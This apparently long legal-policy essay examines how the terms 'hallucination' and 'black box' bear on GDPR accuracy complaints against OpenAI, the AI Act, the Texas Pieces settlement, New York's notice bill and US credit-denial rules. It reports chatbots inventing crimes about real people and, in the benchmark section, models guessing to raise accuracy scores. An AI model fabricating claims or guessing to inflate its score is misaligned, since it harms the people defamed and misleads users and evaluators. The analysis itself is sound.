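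"Confabulation" has not replaced "hallucination" in American debate. Erickson and Blackburn both said "hallucinate" or "hallucination" when they argued about Gemma, more than a year after the Profile came out. In May 2026 Brookings, which cites the Profile with approval, still noted that people often call false outputs hallucinations. NIST's term reaches some readers through reprints, such as the abridged Profile in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often later NIST documents, other agencies or legislatures use the term.

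Lawmakers may not need a special name for the failure. Before chatbots began inventing facts about people, European data protection law already required personal data to be accurate.

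## European data protection law and the demand for accuracy

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to keep the personal data they handle accurate. The EU's 1995 data protection directive stated this duty in nearly the same words, five years before Baker and Kanade wrote of "hallucinated" pixels, so the duty cannot have come from the metaphor. The metaphor could still have influenced how people apply the duty to chatbots, for example by making a false statement look like a technical fault that better engineering will fix.

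Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose for which they are used. Article 16 gives people the right to have errors about themselves corrected. Article 17 lets them demand erasure in certain cases, such as when an organisation has processed their data unlawfully. A breach of the accuracy principle can bring a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

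These rules suit a database. A bank that has the wrong birthday for a customer can find the record and change it. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that the right to correction presumes that somebody can trace an error to a particular item of data. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, there was no entry for an engineer to edit.

### Two complaints against OpenAI

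The first well-known test of these rights also concerned a birthday. On 29 April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority about ChatGPT. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), a public figure had asked the chatbot for his date of birth, and it repeatedly gave wrong answers instead of telling him that it lacked the information. noyb said OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the data, saying correction was impossible, and had not disclosed what data it held about him or where the data came from.

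Fortune (2024) quotes Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb: "The technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around." She added that nobody may use a system to generate data about individuals if the system cannot produce accurate and transparent results. Taken literally, this rule would stop most chatbots from answering questions about people. Her position is a narrower version of Senator Blackburn's demand that Google shut Gemma down, but de Graaf argued from the GDPR without using a metaphor.

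The second complaint involved a much worse falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that the chatbot told him he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. Its answer gave his full name and mixed the invented crime with details that resembled his real life. Holmen feared that readers would think there was "no smoke without fire".

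noyb filed his complaint with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, on 20 March 2025. On its case page, noyb says it wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune its model, meaning train it further, "to eliminate inaccurate results". Holmen also wants the authority to fine the company.

The first of these orders would be much easier to obey than the second. OpenAI could delete the conversation and block answers about Holmen, although filtering a name also hides true information about everyone who shares it. No developer could guarantee correct answers about everyone, but a model that declined to answer when it lacked the facts would have satisfied the man who asked for his birthday.

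Neither complaint appears to have produced a decision. The GDPR's "one-stop shop" gives cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment. For OpenAI that is Ireland, whose Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the company's Irish subsidiary in February 2024. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement in the first case in May 2024 and concluded in September that it could not decide the case alone. By January 2025 the file had reached a complaint-handling unit in Dublin, and it was still pending in late 2025. The Norwegian complaint took the same route, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, twenty months after filing it.

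The DPC may first have to decide whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all. Jansen suggests in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. Holmen's complaint looks strong on that test, since ChatGPT presented the story as fact and he was easy to identify. The right to correction also suggests that false statements can be personal data, because it would have little use otherwise.

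Robby Starbuck, who had a similar grievance against Google, sued for defamation, while Holmen went to a regulator and asked for deletion and retraining. They acted differently because different laws were available to them, not because of the metaphor, which was the same in both cases.

The only penalty European authorities have imposed on a company for ChatGPT's handling of personal data is the 15 million euro fine that the Italian data protection authority gave OpenAI in November 2024. The Court of Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction, because the case should have gone to Ireland, and did not examine the alleged breaches. Lawyers' summaries disagree about whether inaccuracy was one of those breaches. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025)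 includes it, but ADVANT Nctm's detailed list of articles does not.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that no other European authority had published a final decision about the months after ChatGPT's launch. Informal pressure achieved more. Within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced age checks. These changes were useful, but none of them makes a chatbot's answers more accurate.

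### How regulators applied the principle

While the complaints were pending, regulators explained how they thought the accuracy principle should work. In May 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, published its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The taskforce thought these warnings helped people avoid misreading the output but, as Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reports, found them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

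A company might reply that accuracy depends on purpose, and a language model's purpose is to write plausible text. According to the law firm William Fry, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model and not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it was still concerned that users would mistake invented output for fact, and it wanted OpenAI to explain clearly that the output is probabilistic. These views were preliminary. iTnews Asia's *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards* notes that national investigations were still open and that the findings represented a "common denominator" among the authorities.

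The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, gave purpose more weight. Britain kept the GDPR's accuracy principle after leaving the EU. In its *Generative AI third call for evidence*, the ICO distinguished accuracy in data protection law, which means whether personal data are correct, from statistical accuracy, which means how often a model's output is correct. A model with high statistical accuracy can still produce a false and damaging claim about someone.

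According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the British position does not require generative AI to be 100 percent statistically accurate. The accuracy required depends on the model's purpose, so a model that helps make decisions about people must be accurate, while one that invents plots for computer games need not be. Developers should say which uses they permit and tell users how reliable the output is. In its response to the consultation, *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, the ICO kept the link between accuracy and purpose but acknowledged that respondents disagreed about how much statistical accuracy to require.

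This purpose-based approach is sensible for games, but it does not fully cover cases where people use a general chatbot for something its developer did not intend. After the Gemma dispute, Google said it had never meant the model for factual questions. Such a statement could help a company under this approach, although the ICO's emphasis on clear communication suggests that stating it only in the documentation would not be enough.

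The Swedish authority, IMY, addressed hallucination most directly. Li and colleagues report that its 2025 guidance treats the accuracy principle as a practical means of reducing hallucinations. The guidance suggests that developers have the model retrieve reliable documents before answering, set a minimum confidence level below which it does not answer, or have a person review the output.

The word "confabulation" would lead us to expect two of these measures, reliable documents and human review, but IMY recommended them for "hallucinations". The passages that journalists quoted from the EDPB's taskforce refer to "biased or made up outputs", and noyb called Holmen's story a "fake output". All three relied on the same accuracy principle, which suggests that the duty came from the law and not from the term each body used.

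The law may have supplied some misleading assumptions too. Li and colleagues criticise the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, for advice that concentrates on checking training data. Clean records do much to make a database accurate, but Kalai and colleagues proved that a model can write falsehoods even after training on error-free text. The Supervisor did add that controlling a model's output is equally important.

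Checking the training data would have done particularly little to help someone like Holmen. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), researchers have repeatedly found that models fabricate more about things that rarely appear in their training data. Most private individuals hardly appear there. A developer could therefore report excellent accuracy on questions about presidents and film stars while its model still put private individuals at risk of harmful false claims.

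### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU has a separate accuracy rule for AI systems, which covers more than personal data but applies to fewer products. Article 15 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". It sets no percentage, but providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used to calculate this.

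High-risk systems include those for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. A general-purpose model falls under Article 15 only when it becomes part of such a system. If an ordinary chatbot falsely describes someone as a murderer, Article 15 does not apply, and that person has to rely on the GDPR.

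Li and colleagues think this leaves out many uses where mistakes matter, such as summarising legal documents or answering questions about health. They have a point, but one of their examples, evaluating CVs, is wrong because Annex III covers systems that employers use to assess job applicants.

Article 15 also predates the public debate about hallucination. The European Commission included it in the bill it proposed in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. By the time legislators settled the rules for general-purpose models, ChatGPT was famous and "hallucination" was in general use. They could have extended the accuracy requirement to these models, but instead they required documentation and, for the models they considered most powerful, evaluation and mitigation of "systemic risks". Li and colleagues note that the code of practice for those models lists risks such as cybercrime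 and the design of chemical weapons but leaves out hallucination. The word's wide use therefore did not lead legislators to adopt an accuracy mandate for general-purpose models, although this was where it was most likely to do so.

### Do regulators rely too much on accuracy?

Li and colleagues argue that the way people understand hallucination has distorted regulation. If officials see it as a technical failure to get facts right, they will demand higher accuracy and may overlook other harms. Li and colleagues argue that pursuing accuracy can also aggravate those harms or create new ones, which they call the "accuracy paradox". They want regulators to combine improvements in accuracy with other safeguards, such as models that express uncertainty and present more than one point of view.

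Part of the argument concerns trust. People check a reliable system less often, so they are more likely to miss the errors that remain. Simple arithmetic shows when this would make an improvement harmful:

errors that get through = number of answers × error rate × share of answers nobody checks

Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and users check 80 percent of the answers and catch every error in those. Twenty errors get through. A better model halves the error rate, but its users relax and check only 20 percent of the answers. Now 40 errors get through, so the paradox is possible. But the unchecked share can grow at most fivefold in this example, from 20 to 100 percent, so a model that makes less than a fifth as many errors must let fewer through, even if everyone stops checking. If users hardly check anything to begin with, a modest improvement in accuracy is enough to reduce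 the number of errors that get through.

Li and colleagues also point out that a model can mislead people without saying anything false. One user reported that ChatGPT had recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such incidents to hallucination, but Li and colleagues reply that outsiders can hardly rule out a commercial motive. The label matters because a company can promise to reduce hallucinations but would have to disclose advertisements. Choosing between these remedies requires knowing whether anyone paid for the recommendation, which an accuracy test would not reveal.

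This gap in accuracy rules is real, but it is not a paradox, because a rule against false statements does not cause the hidden advertising it fails to prevent. The gap also looks larger because Li and colleagues define hallucination very broadly, to include flattery, oversimplification and a false impression of consensus. Accuracy is bound to be an inadequate remedy for hallucination defined that way.

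Their last major concern is that developers will avoid complaints about inaccuracy by training models to repeat mainstream views, leaving people less exposed to dissent and less inclined to think for themselves. They cite three experiments, none of which tests this. In one, 293 people wrote stories with or without AI assistance, and the assisted stories resembled one another more. In another, 54 people wrote essays, and those who used a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. In the third, GPT-4 often persuaded people more effectively than human opponents did. The experiments compared AI with no AI, or with people, but not a more accurate model with a less accurate one, so they cannot show that accuracy caused the harm.

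European regulators give accuracy a prominent place in their guidance, as Li and colleagues document, but they also recommend other measures. The ICO asks developers to communicate uncertainty. IMY recommends confidence thresholds and human review, which resemble some of the safeguards that Li and colleagues want. For the high-risk systems covered by Article 15, the AI Act also requires human oversight, risk management and information for users.

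The Data Protection Commission, the regulator now responsible for noyb's complaints, seems to concentrate on matters other than accuracy. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws lessons from its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025. The observations on AI technologies have headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy, though the subject may come up under other headings.

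The accuracy principle came before the narrow idea of hallucination, which also counts against the claim that this idea led regulators to accuracy. If everyone had called the same outputs "bullshit" or "mirages", noyb would still have cited Article 5(1)(d), the provision that most obviously covers a false accusation. Another word might have led authorities to make more use of the GDPR's requirement that processing be fair, but Li and colleagues give no example of this.

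### Why counting right answers rewards guessing

Their warning is more convincing when it concerns one measure of accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Developers often advertise this number, but a model that makes more false statements can score higher because, as Kalai and colleagues pointed out, a wrong guess scores no worse than no answer.

Two hypothetical models are given the same 100 questions. Model A answers them all and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Model B gets 65 right and 5 wrong, and responds "I don't know" to the other 30. Model A is better by the usual measure, accuracy, at 70 percent against 65, but Model B makes a sixth as many errors.

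The two models could contain the same factual information. In that case, A guessed on the 30 questions that B declined, giving 5 correct answers, which raised its score by five points, and 25 false ones. If some of the questions were about people like Holmen, any guess about them could have been an accusation.

Penalizing errors reverses the ranking. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, A scores 70 − 90 = −20 and B scores 65 − 15 = 50. In the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, a penalty of 3 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75 percent, because 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. (Their paper mistakenly gives 2.) B scores higher than A whenever the penalty is more than a fifth of a point.

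OpenAI's models have shown the same pattern. In a blog post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate but made nearly three times as many errors. The table also shows the score each model would receive with a penalty of 3.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given | Score with penalty |
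|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | −20 |
| Model B (invented) | 65 | 5 | 30 | 93% | 50 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24% | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 46% | −56 |

Both real models score below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. The comparison is a little unfair because the models weren't told about a penalty, whereas they would be in the tests that Kalai and colleagues propose. If told, a good model would answer fewer questions as the penalty for errors rose, and an auditor could check whether it does.

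They also want developers to change the main benchmarks instead of adding a separate test for hallucinations. A model that does well on one honesty test but loses points for honesty on dozens of others will still look worse overall. Giving a model access to a search engine, or to reliable documents as IMY suggests, reduces errors but does not remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores at least as well as admitting ignorance.

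The wording of an accuracy mandate can therefore determine which model is approved. A regulator who required at least 68 percent of answers to be right would approve model A and reject model B, while one who allowed false answers to at most 10 percent of questions would approve B and reject A. Article 15 leaves this choice open, since it refers to an appropriate level of accuracy without specifying how providers should count questions the system declines.

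The GDPR's accuracy principle is closer to the second rule. "I don't know when he was born" contains no inaccurate personal data, so a chatbot's refusal to answer does not breach the principle, while a guess very likely does. noyb's first complaint drew the same distinction, objecting that ChatGPT had kept supplying wrong birthdays instead of saying it lacked the information. So the law that Li and colleagues criticise for its focus on accuracy gives developers a reason to stop models from guessing, even though the benchmarks encourage it.

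A model can meet a limit on false answers by refusing to answer almost anything. Refusal would be fine for questions about a stranger's criminal record, but a doctor who needs to know about a drug interaction may be worse off with a model that declines than with one that is usually right and shows its sources. Accuracy and error rates mean little unless the company also publishes how many questions its model declined and what kinds of questions were in the test.

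## The Texas settlement over a "hallucination rate"

A company can also mislead buyers with its own accuracy figure. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Paxton alleged that Pieces had advertised a "hallucination rate" that was probably inaccurate. The two sides disagreed about the number, but neither objected to the word "hallucination".

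### From a metaphor to a number

In a press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) said its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 hospital patients. The company used the metaphor to name a measurement, a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1 percent, and said it guaranteed its low rate by contract. Its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, also called this an "error rate" and said the company was on track for less than one error in a million summaries.

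The advertising that Paxton investigated gave a much lower figure. According to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), Pieces claimed "critical" and "severe" hallucination rates of less than 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000. The opening summary of the 2023 press release gave the rate as "<.001" without a percent sign, which means less than one in 1,000. A hospital could not have told from the advertised number whether the software had improved a hundredfold or somebody had added a percent sign by mistake.

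The difference matters because Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At that volume, a rate of one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 severe hallucinations, while a rate of one per 1,000 would mean about 5,400.

### What Pieces agreed to

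The settlement, which Texas calls an assurance of voluntary compliance, requires Pieces to define any metric it advertises, as Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains. Pieces must also state how it calculates the metric and warn customers about harmful uses of its products. It paid nothing, although the statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

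Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that this rate was the settlement's "sole focus". Texas Attorney General Paxton's press release said an investigation had found deceptive claims that put "the public interest at risk". Pieces complained, in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, that the release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, and Pieces can ask the attorney general to end it after one. No court ruled on the allegation, so the settlement does not establish whether the advertised rate was true.

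Paxton needed no new law for the case, which Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024) traces to the state's 1973 consumer protection act. The act prohibits false, misleading or deceptive trade practices, and it is too old to have been inspired by any metaphor for AI errors. Paxton stretched it a little, since, as Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* points out, Pieces sold its software to hospitals, not consumers.

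Paxton could have brought the same case if Pieces had advertised an "error rate" or a "confabulation rate", because the number made the claim testable. His press release also used "error rate" for the company's metric. Privacy World explains "hallucination" in almost the same words that NIST used to define "confabulation".

### How many summaries would someone have to check?

Testing a claim of one in 100,000 takes a very large sample. Suppose a reviewer checks n summaries, chosen independently at random, and finds no severe hallucination. If the true rate is p, the probability of this happening is

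(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this probability at 5 percent. For small p, the solution is very close to

p = 3/n

If a reviewer checks a random sample of summaries and finds no severe hallucinations, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of severe hallucinations is about three divided by the number of summaries checked. This is often called the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the reviewer would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding none. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, the reviewer would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person.

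Finding no errors in a smaller sample proves much less. A reviewer who finds none in 10,000 summaries can claim only that the error rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the advertised rate. Software with ten times the advertised error rate would still have a 37 percent chance of producing no errors in that sample.

Finding one or two errors does not refute the claim, but it raises the number of summaries needed to support it.

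| Claimed rate | Summaries to check if no errors turn up | If one turns up | If two turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 1,000 (Pieces, 2023) | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Under 1 in 100,000 (later advertising) | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |
| Under 1 in a million (Pieces' stated aim) | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

No sample can show that the rate is zero, because 3/n never reaches zero. Abridge, another maker of clinical notes software, nevertheless titled a paper on its methods *The Science of Confabulation Elimination: Toward Hallucination-Free AI-Generated Clinical Notes*. The company evidently treats the two clinical words as interchangeable. The text uses the more careful term "near-elimination".

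### What counts as a hallucination, and who checks

The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half of the severe ones, they must check 600,000 summaries without finding one, instead of 300,000. In Pieces' press release, the chief medical officer of a Houston hospital cited the low percentage of edits that clinicians had made as a sign of quality. Few edits may mean that the summaries were good, or that busy doctors did not compare them with the records.

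The rule also assumes that the summaries are independent, and Pieces' summaries probably were not. A million summaries for 72,000 patients is about 14 per patient. Software that invents an allergy in one summary may well repeat it in the patient's next one, so 14 clean summaries of one patient provide less evidence than clean summaries of 14 patients. If we count each patient only once, a perfect result for all 72,000 would support a rate of about 0.004 percent. That would have been more than enough to support the company's 2023 claim, but not its later one.

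The definition can matter more than the sample. A company might count errors per summary or per statement. If a summary contains 20 statements, one hallucination in 100,000 statements is roughly one in 5,000 summaries. The company also has to decide what makes a hallucination "severe" and whether omissions count. A summary that leaves out a real allergy contains no false statement, but it can be as dangerous as one that invents an allergy.

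The error rate also depends on whether a summary is compared with the patient's record or with the facts about the patient. If the record gives the wrong drug and the software copies it, the summary matches the record but is still wrong. Pieces compared its own rate of less than 0.1 percent with studies reporting that up to 10 percent of medical records contain serious factual errors. That comparison is unfair if the company counted only the errors its software added, because a summary can also contain errors copied from the record.

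Replacing "hallucination" with "error" would not answer these questions. The settlement is therefore right to require a definition and a method, much as NIST advises developers to check that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. But it does not set a maximum error rate. Unlike European data protection law, which imposes a duty of accuracy, the settlement would let Pieces sell software that hallucinated in 2 percent of summaries, provided the company disclosed this and did not mislead hospitals in other ways.

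### New York's notice

A legislature can ask for much less than a hallucination rate. In 2024 Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several New York state lawmakers, including Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez. The two Democrats then introduced a bill to make companies warn users that AI output may be inaccurate (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). When Google's model invented similar allegations about Marsha Blackburn, she told the company to shut it down. News reports described both failures as hallucinations, so the word cannot explain why Blackburn wanted a shutdown and Vanel and Gonzalez wanted a warning.

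The bill grew milder as it moved through the legislature. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S934* (2025) required a warning designed to consistently remind users that output may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate". The Senate passed this version by 60 votes to 1 in March 2025, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill* (2025). The final text, New York State Assembly's *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025), calls for a "notice" instead of a warning and mentions only inaccuracy. Neither version used the word "hallucination". Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026) adds that legislators cut the maximum penalty from 25,000 dollars per violation to 1,000. Each user who saw no notice would still have counted as a separate violation, so a company with 10,000 such users could have owed 10 million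 dollars.

Lawmakers gave the bill final approval in March 2026. A lawyer told Pluribus News that it would probably be the first law of its kind in the United States (*N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement*). But Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026. She objected that it covered all generative AI, including artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and might therefore violate free speech protections.

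Business groups had made similar objections. The Business Council's *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)* complained that the bill applied even to systems that posed no risk of harm. In August, the American Fintech Council's *AFC Request to Veto Artificial Intelligence Warning Legislation* (2026) told Hochul that the notice was "one-size-fits-all", and her veto statement used the same phrase. The phrase is too common to show that she took it from the letter, but Campbell found that trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta, as well as Netflix and the Motion Picture Association, had lobbied on the bill.

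Hochul's practical objection is sound, because "may be inaccurate" means little on a tool for drawing dragons. Her constitutional objection is less certain. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that a federal court upheld another New York law requiring sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, though that ruling is under appeal. The price notice is also easier to defend because it states a definite fact about a particular transaction. Vanel hopes to reach a compromise with the governor in 2027.

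Other states have mostly required a different kind of notice. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. The disclosures it tracks include reminders that a chatbot is not human, prompts to take a break, and disclaimers about professional services. Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) reviews twelve laws on chatbots that simulate conversation or companionship, three already in force and nine due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but the review describes no duty to warn them that answers may be wrong. Colorado's law comes closest to addressing false answers, since it restricts claims that a chatbot is a licensed professional, such as a doctor, dietitian or lawyer.

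These laws respond mainly to fears about children, emotional dependence and suicide. If "hallucination" had been driving state legislation, we would expect more notices about accuracy.

### Do warnings make people check?

A notice can reduce harm only if it changes what people do with an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) divides this into three steps: doubting an answer, checking it, and deciding whether to rely on it. Across the studies it reviews, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures organisations can easily adopt. In one experiment, medical students using ChatGPT to help with diagnoses followed its advice about as much whether or not they saw the standard warning that it can make mistakes. In another study, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did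 not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements.

Most people may already know what the notice would tell them. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mainly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 82 percent knew about hallucinations and about two thirds had noticed one themselves. Yet 49 percent said hallucinations had not changed their trust. They also cite an international survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI output. They recruited their own respondents through a university, LinkedIn and email, so those respondents may know more about AI than most people do.

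Unchanged trust can be reasonable, since someone who already doubted chatbots has no reason to doubt them more. Several respondents said they relied on ChatGPT for trivial questions but not for important ones. A concrete example seems to have reduced trust among some people who had known nothing about the problem. After seeing a hallucination in the survey, one respondent wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now felt insecure. This is an anecdote, but it suggests why a permanent notice at the bottom of the screen may achieve so little.

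More specific information looks more useful. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people who learned where an AI system tended to fail caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately across three kinds of task. The Texas settlement is closer to this approach than New York's bill. Hospital staff who know that summaries often confuse two similar drugs know what to look for. An inflated accuracy figure could have the opposite effect, because a nurse who believes that severe errors occur once in 100,000 summaries has a good reason not to check them.

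Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on an answer, and few directly measured whether they doubted or checked it. A warning could make people check more often without helping them find the error, and a study that recorded only their final decision would not show the extra checking.

Notices may benefit companies more than users. OpenAI's warnings helped it win the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, but that protection has limits. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading advice, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

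In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, source citations worked better than general warnings because they make an answer easier to check. Explanations did not reliably help. When a system explained its answer without giving sources, people relied on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong.

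## "Black box" in credit law and in demands for interpretability

Someone who is refused a loan may want an explanation so that she can correct a mistake in her file, improve her chances next time, or find out whether the bank discriminated against her. US law has given applicants a right to specific reasons since the 1970s. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they must still give these reasons when a "black-box" model makes the decision. People use "black box" in several senses, which call for different remedies.

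### A complex box, a locked box and a flight recorder

A black box can be a system too complex to understand. Even a lender that owns a model and has all its code may be unable to work out why the model rejected an applicant. The obvious remedies are a simpler model or interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

A black box can also be a system that somebody keeps secret. A credit agency may understand its own formula but refuse to show it to anyone. Interpretability research would not help in that case, because the customer needs the agency to disclose the formula, or an auditor needs access to it.

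To an air accident investigator, a black box is a flight recorder, which is meant to help explain failures. An official who applied this meaning to AI would require companies to keep records.

Complexity and secrecy often occur together, but they don't have to. A five-line formula kept in a safe is secret but simple. Google's Gemma is complex, but anyone can download it. Access to the model's files did not settle the argument between Google and Senator Blackburn about why it had invented an accusation against her.

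| Meaning of "black box" | Remedy it suggests | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex to follow | Interpretability research, or a simpler model | The company may keep what it learns to itself |
| Kept secret | Disclosure, or access for auditors | Outsiders may not understand what they see |
| Flight recorder | Record-keeping | Records show what happened, but not always why |

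The Institute for Law & AI's atlas of analogies lists "black box" among the terms for what AI is. That classification fits opacity caused by complexity better than opacity caused by secrecy, because a company chooses to keep a formula secret, and a legislature can overrule that choice without any advance in science.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The CFPB put the metaphor in the headline of its 26 May 2022 press release, promising to protect the public from black-box credit models. In the release, the agency's director, Rohit Chopra, said that companies are "not absolved of their legal responsibilities" when they let such a model make lending decisions (CFPB, 2022). Financial Services Perspectives reports that he added that applicants keep their right to an explanation even if the company uses "a complex algorithm that it doesn't understand".

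CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) uses "black-box" once, in quotation marks, as a name people sometimes give to uninterpretable models. Otherwise it refers to "complex algorithms", and it bases its argument on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements the Act.

Under these rules, a lender must give specific reasons when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. It cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The reasons must be the main factors that the lender actually used, even if the applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness, as with "age of automobile", an example in Regulation B's official commentary. The lender also cannot tick the closest reason on a sample form if the real one is missing.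 The CFPB concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to state its reasons accurately.

Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. According to the Senate report that the CFPB cites, the duty would support the ban on discrimination and help consumers understand a refusal. A court said in 1983 that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. The duty was already 46 years old when the CFPB used the "black box" metaphor, so the metaphor cannot have suggested it. Lenders would have had the same obligations if the CFPB had written "hard-to-interpret models".

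The metaphor also fits the remedy poorly, because it suggests opening up the model, and the CFPB did not ask lenders to publish their models or explain how they work. The official commentary says that a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". The metaphor probably drew attention, which is useful to an agency that wants to remind lenders of an old rule.

On 12 May 2025, under a new administration, the CFPB withdrew the guidance and a 2023 circular on sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the official notice, which describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but says the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

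Lenders still owe applicants specific reasons, because an agency cannot repeal an Act of Congress by withdrawing its own guidance. That legal duty existed before the CFPB called anything a "black box". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has explained to consumer lawyers how they can still use the withdrawn documents in court. However, federal enforcement looks less likely than it did in 2022. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the CFPB has since eliminated or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, and that two organisations sued over the changes in October 2026.

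### Why a reason is not a mechanism

A legally adequate reason for denying credit can leave out nearly everything about how the lender's model works. Suppose a lender awards up to 40 points for payment history, 30 for income and 30 for time in the same job, and requires a total of 60. An applicant scores 50, losing 30 points on payment history, 15 on time in her job and 5 on income. The lender can tell her that the main reason was missed payments. She does not learn how many points each factor carries or why the lender thinks missed payments predict default.

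In this system, the reason is at least easy to identify, because the points add up. In more complex models, the factors interact. For example, a model might refuse anyone who has recently moved house or changed jobs, and an applicant may have done both. If an analyst changes one fact at a time, neither seems to matter, because the other is enough for a refusal. If the analyst tries every combination and averages the results, each fact gets half the responsibility. Both methods describe the model correctly, but only the second produces reasons that a lender could put in a letter.

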